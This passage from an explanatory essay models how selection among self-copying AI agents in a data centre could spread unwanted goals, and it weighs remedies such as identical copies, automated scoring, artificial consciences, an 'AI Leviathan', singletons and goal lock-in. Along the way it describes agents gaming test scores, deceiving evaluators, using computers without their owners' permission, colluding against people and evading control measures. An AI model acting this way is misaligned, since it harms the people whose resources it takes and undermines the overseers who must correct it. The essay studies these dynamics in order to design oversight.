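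This works only if type A can close the whole gap. If cataloguing maps uses resources that A can't save elsewhere, and this leaves a tenth of the original gap, B still reaches half the population, but in about 119 generations instead of 21. Type A agents could remove the rest of the gap by building successors that don't catalogue maps, but agents that protect their goal would refuse unless the successors planned to catalogue maps later.

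## Ways to weaken or redirect selection

When types A and B copy exactly, type B's share of the data centre changes in each generation by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(w_B-w_A)}{\bar w},$$

where $p$ is B's share, $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the growth rates of the two types, and $\bar w$ is the population's mean growth rate. Anyone who wants to slow this shift can reduce the inherited variation, $p(1-p)$, or narrow the gap in growth. They can also allow fewer generations, so that fewer changes add up. Reducing the number of independent competitors helps with all of these, because fewer parties then have to agree.

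### Fewer inherited differences

If the operator replaces all 1,000 agents with exact copies of a single agent, no variation remains and selection stops. But if the operator picks that agent at random, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is a B, and then every agent in the data centre will be a B. Starting from only a few originals is therefore risky unless somebody examines them first. Examining one file is easier than examining a thousand, but every agent will share any fault that the examination misses.

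The copies also have to stay the same. Comparing hashes can ensure this for weights, much as encrypted instructions would for Yudkowsky's nanomachines, but agents that keep notes will soon differ again. The operator could wipe the notes each time an agent is copied, though this would also erase anything useful the agents had learned.

Freitas and Merkle suggest limiting what a replicator can build. Von Neumann's design could construct anything it had instructions for, but a machine can copy itself without that general ability, and without it the machine is much less able to evolve. A coding agent comes close to having that general ability for software, since it can write almost any program, including an altered version of itself, and customers pay for that ability.

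*Metagoals Endowing* (2024) doubts that fixed parts can keep an advanced system's goals from changing. If some parts can't change and others adapt easily, the system will often adjust the adaptable parts to work around the fixed ones. The paper presents this as a strong feeling, not a result, but agents with frozen weights and editable notes do have this mix of fixed and adaptable parts.

### Changing what earns computing power

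When people decide which programs get more computing power by talking to them, selection favours programs that seem useful, whether or not they are. Harris therefore suggests allocating computing power automatically, based on each program's results on well-defined computational tasks.

Harris concedes that programs could still exploit flaws in the tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's search exploited a flaw in its test, and his model implies that such exploitation could become extensive. The proof that selection maximises deception applies to any trait that adds to fitness and evolves independently of capability, so under the same conditions it also applies to tricks that raise an automated score.

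Automated tasks may still be the better choice where someone can specify the work precisely. Engineers can correct a faulty scoring program and rescore all the old results, but they can't stop people from liking flattery.

Hendrycks describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game whose score depended on hitting targets along the course. It went in circles hitting the same three targets, crashed into other boats and caught fire. It never finished the race but outscored agents that followed the course. If that score had determined which agents people copied, the population would have filled with agents that circled the targets instead of finishing the race.

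A task can also do damage by failing to measure something important. Suppose 90 per cent of agents protect customers' data, this slows their growth by 1 per cent, and the task measures only finished work. Although nobody rewards carelessness, the agents that protect data shrink to about 1 per cent of the population after 650 generations, as type A does with the same disadvantage.

Dropping a bad rule doesn't undo its effects. Hendrycks retells an anecdote about colonial Delhi, where the government paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. When the government cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. Similarly, a company that abandons a flawed test still has the agents the test favoured, and it needs a new rule to remove them.

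### Motives and limits on action

Hendrycks proposes several remedies. The first is for developers to choose training objectives carefully, so that AI systems learn goals that match what people want. This affects the goals systems have when they enter the population, but selection can still change how common those goals are afterwards.

He also proposes limits inside the system, such as an artificial conscience, a separate module that assesses each action an agent is considering and removes the unacceptable ones. It would work even when nobody was watching, provided the agent couldn't disable it. But a conscience that blocks profitable actions slows the agent's growth, so lineages without one will spread unless people refuse to run them.

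A rule that agents must report their plans honestly may favour agents that are wrong about themselves, because an agent that sincerely believes a harmful plan is safe can pass an honesty check. Hendrycks points to human self-deception as a precedent, citing a survey in which 94 per cent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

Since every safeguard misses some bad systems, Hendrycks recommends combining several that fail in different ways. If three independent safeguards each miss one bad system in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three. Copying weakens this protection. If a system gets through because of an inherited trait, its copies will tend to get through too, so the one-in-a-thousand figure applies to new variants and not to the descendants of one that has already passed.

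All these remedies require people to keep control over which systems run. Hendrycks advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades because rights would limit people's ability to influence the systems' fitness. Withholding rights would be a serious wrong if the systems could suffer, so he also advises against building any that can.

### Fewer generations

An operator can slow selection, without knowing anything about the agents' goals, by forbidding copies of copies. Every new agent would come from a master file that only the operator could replace. If agents copy themselves once a week, type B passes half of the population in about five months. If the operator instead chose a new mix of master files twice a year, and type B's relative growth per round stayed the same, passing half would take more than ten years.

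A rule that limits how often the population changes doesn't limit the size of each change, so a single redesign can still give every successor a new goal. The longer interval between changes helps only if people use it to examine the next version.

Agents that wait before copying themselves are also at a disadvantage against rivals that don't, since a shorter copying cycle raises fitness. A company can impose a slow cycle on its own agents, but it can't protect them from competition with another company's faster-copying agents.

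### Fewer independent competitors

Hendrycks argues that steering each AI agent is different from steering the system they form together. AI agents with reasonable goals could work against each other, as two US agencies did in 2010, when the Department of Agriculture ran a campaign urging Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat. Competition could also push AI agents into risks that none of them wanted.

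He therefore proposes an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state with a monopoly on legitimate force. AI systems with different goals would band together, with people's help, against any system that tried to dominate or exploit the others. This would reduce the evolutionary fitness of aggressive systems. The coalition would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if its members colluded against people.

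To prevent collusion, people might make the systems' propagation depend on human wellbeing, for example by designing them to malfunction without it. Hendrycks thinks this could help for a while but expects selection to favor variants that get around it. A variant that didn't need people would save the resources that other variants spent on people.

He also wants governments to oversee AI much as they oversee aviation. Aviation rules grew out of fatal accidents, but he wants AI rules in place before any occur. He urges companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to end the competitive pressure between them.

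*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a much stronger form of coordination, the singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its territory, including taxes and the allocation of land. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine could all be singletons. A world government wouldn't be one if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

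A singleton could contain many agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and let them compete under rules that it sets. Bostrom thinks a singleton could avoid harmful evolution by deliberately changing which traits promote fitness. His paper *The future of human evolution* argues that, under certain conditions, a globally coordinated policy of this kind would be the only possible remedy.

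In the data centre, the singleton could take a tenth of type B's copies, which would reduce B's growth to 1.8-fold and cancel its advantage, but it would first have to recognise type B. It could instead give agents computing power for cataloguing maps. If this replaced what type A gave up, A would also grow 2.0-fold. But type B agents might then catalogue maps to get the computing power, so the policy would preserve the cataloguing but not necessarily the wish to do it.

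The largest risk is a bad singleton. Today, if a state ruins its economy, its people can leave, other states can overtake it, and more successful societies can inspire reform. Under a bad singleton, people would have nowhere else to go and no outside example to follow. Bostrom notes that a good singleton might reduce this danger by maintaining varied societies within itself. Creating a singleton could also be dangerous, especially if one country tried to impose it on others by force.

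Bostrom thought life originating on Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that the singleton might last forever. To protect a goal for that long, the singleton would have to keep its own goal unchanged too.

### Keeping a goal for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values without loss. Institutions built from AGI systems could then competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

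The preservation relies on digital error correction. Suppose each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year, and a goal's description takes up 50 kilobytes, or 400,000 bits. A single copy will pick up an error about every two and a half years. With three copies, a program can compare them once a year and correct any bit that differs from the other two. An error survives only if the same bit flips in two copies within a year, which happens about once in 800,000 years. With five copies, an uncorrectable error happens about once in 250 billion years.

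These figures assume the copies fail independently. A fire could destroy all five copies if they were in one building, so the institution would have to spread them widely. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could then disrupt the goal's stability.

People can already store files reliably, but AGI would add a workforce that can interpret a stored goal and act on it. The charitable foundation in Christiano's example drifts from its goal because it has to hire people with their own values, whereas an AI institution could staff itself with copies of systems it had already checked.

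A perfectly preserved file doesn't guarantee a stable goal, though. In today's neural networks, goals are mixed up with knowledge and skills in the weights, so further learning may change the goals. Protecting a system's goal might be enough if it were stored in a separate file. The institution could stop its systems from learning, or regularly compare them with stored originals. *Metagoals Endowing* also expresses doubt that having AI systems watch each other for unwanted changes would work for systems at or above the human level.

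Locking an AI's goals, if it works, also preserves any mistakes in them. Hendrycks imagines people building advanced AI in the 1960s and giving it the racist, sexist and anti-gay views that were common then. Today's norms probably have serious flaws too, and an oppressive government could deliberately lock in its own. If people had a 1 per cent chance each year of finding and correcting a mistaken goal, half of such mistakes would be corrected within about 70 years, but a successful lock would prevent any correction.

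Hendrycks proposes a moral parliament as a partial remedy, in which an AI simulates delegates for several moral theories and follows the outcome of their negotiations and votes. Each theory gets seats according to how likely people think it is to be true, such as 40 per cent for utilitarianism and 30 per cent each for Kantianism and virtue ethics. Utilitarian delegates might want to replace people with happier digital minds, while Kantian delegates might forbid killing people but care little about their happiness. The two could agree to let people live and make their lives good. Such compromises make extreme outcomes less likely, but someone still has to assign the seats, and a parliament made permanent in the 1960s would have kept the delegates chosen then.

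### When only some lineages keep a limit

Locking one lineage's goal does not stop other lineages from outgrowing it. Limits on behaviour have the same problem, and they can also create selection where there was none.

Suppose that all agents grow 1.8-fold per generation, partly by using computers without their owners' permission. Lineages that make up 95 per cent of the population agree to stop this unauthorised use, which reduces their growth to 1.5-fold. The other 5 per cent carry on. Their share was constant before the agreement, but afterwards the ratio of violators to compliers rises by a fifth each generation. After 30 generations, violators make up about 93 per cent of the population.

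| Agents that keep the limit at the start | Generations until violators make up half |
|---|---|
| 95% | 16 |
| 99% | 25 |
| 99.9% | 38 |

Nearly complete compliance therefore only delays the result. The delay has some value, because after ten generations the agreement, with 95 per cent compliance, has cut the total number of agents to about a fifth of what it would have been. But the agreement also removes the agents that were willing to keep it. If those agents cared about people more than the others did, average concern for people falls as their share shrinks.

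Hendrycks notes that enforcing the rules against nuclear proliferation has stopped several countries from developing nuclear weapons. Unlike a country that breaks a weapons treaty, a lineage of AI agents that breaks a limit can use the advantage to multiply.

Enforcement can work without catching every violation. In this example, deleting one in six of the violators' copies each generation reduces their growth to 1.5-fold, and deleting more makes them rarer. The deletions have to continue as long as violators remain.

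Compliers could also reward each other. Bostrom describes a moral code whose followers give each other preferential treatment, which can make it worthwhile for others to join. Such treatment might, for example, add 0.4 to a complier's growth factor when all agents follow the code, and proportionally less when fewer do. If 95 per cent follow it, compliers grow 1.88-fold, faster than violators. If only 70 per cent do, compliers grow 1.78-fold, more slowly than violators, and each complier that disappears reduces the benefit to the rest. The code therefore spreads if more than three quarters of the agents already follow it, and collapses if fewer do.
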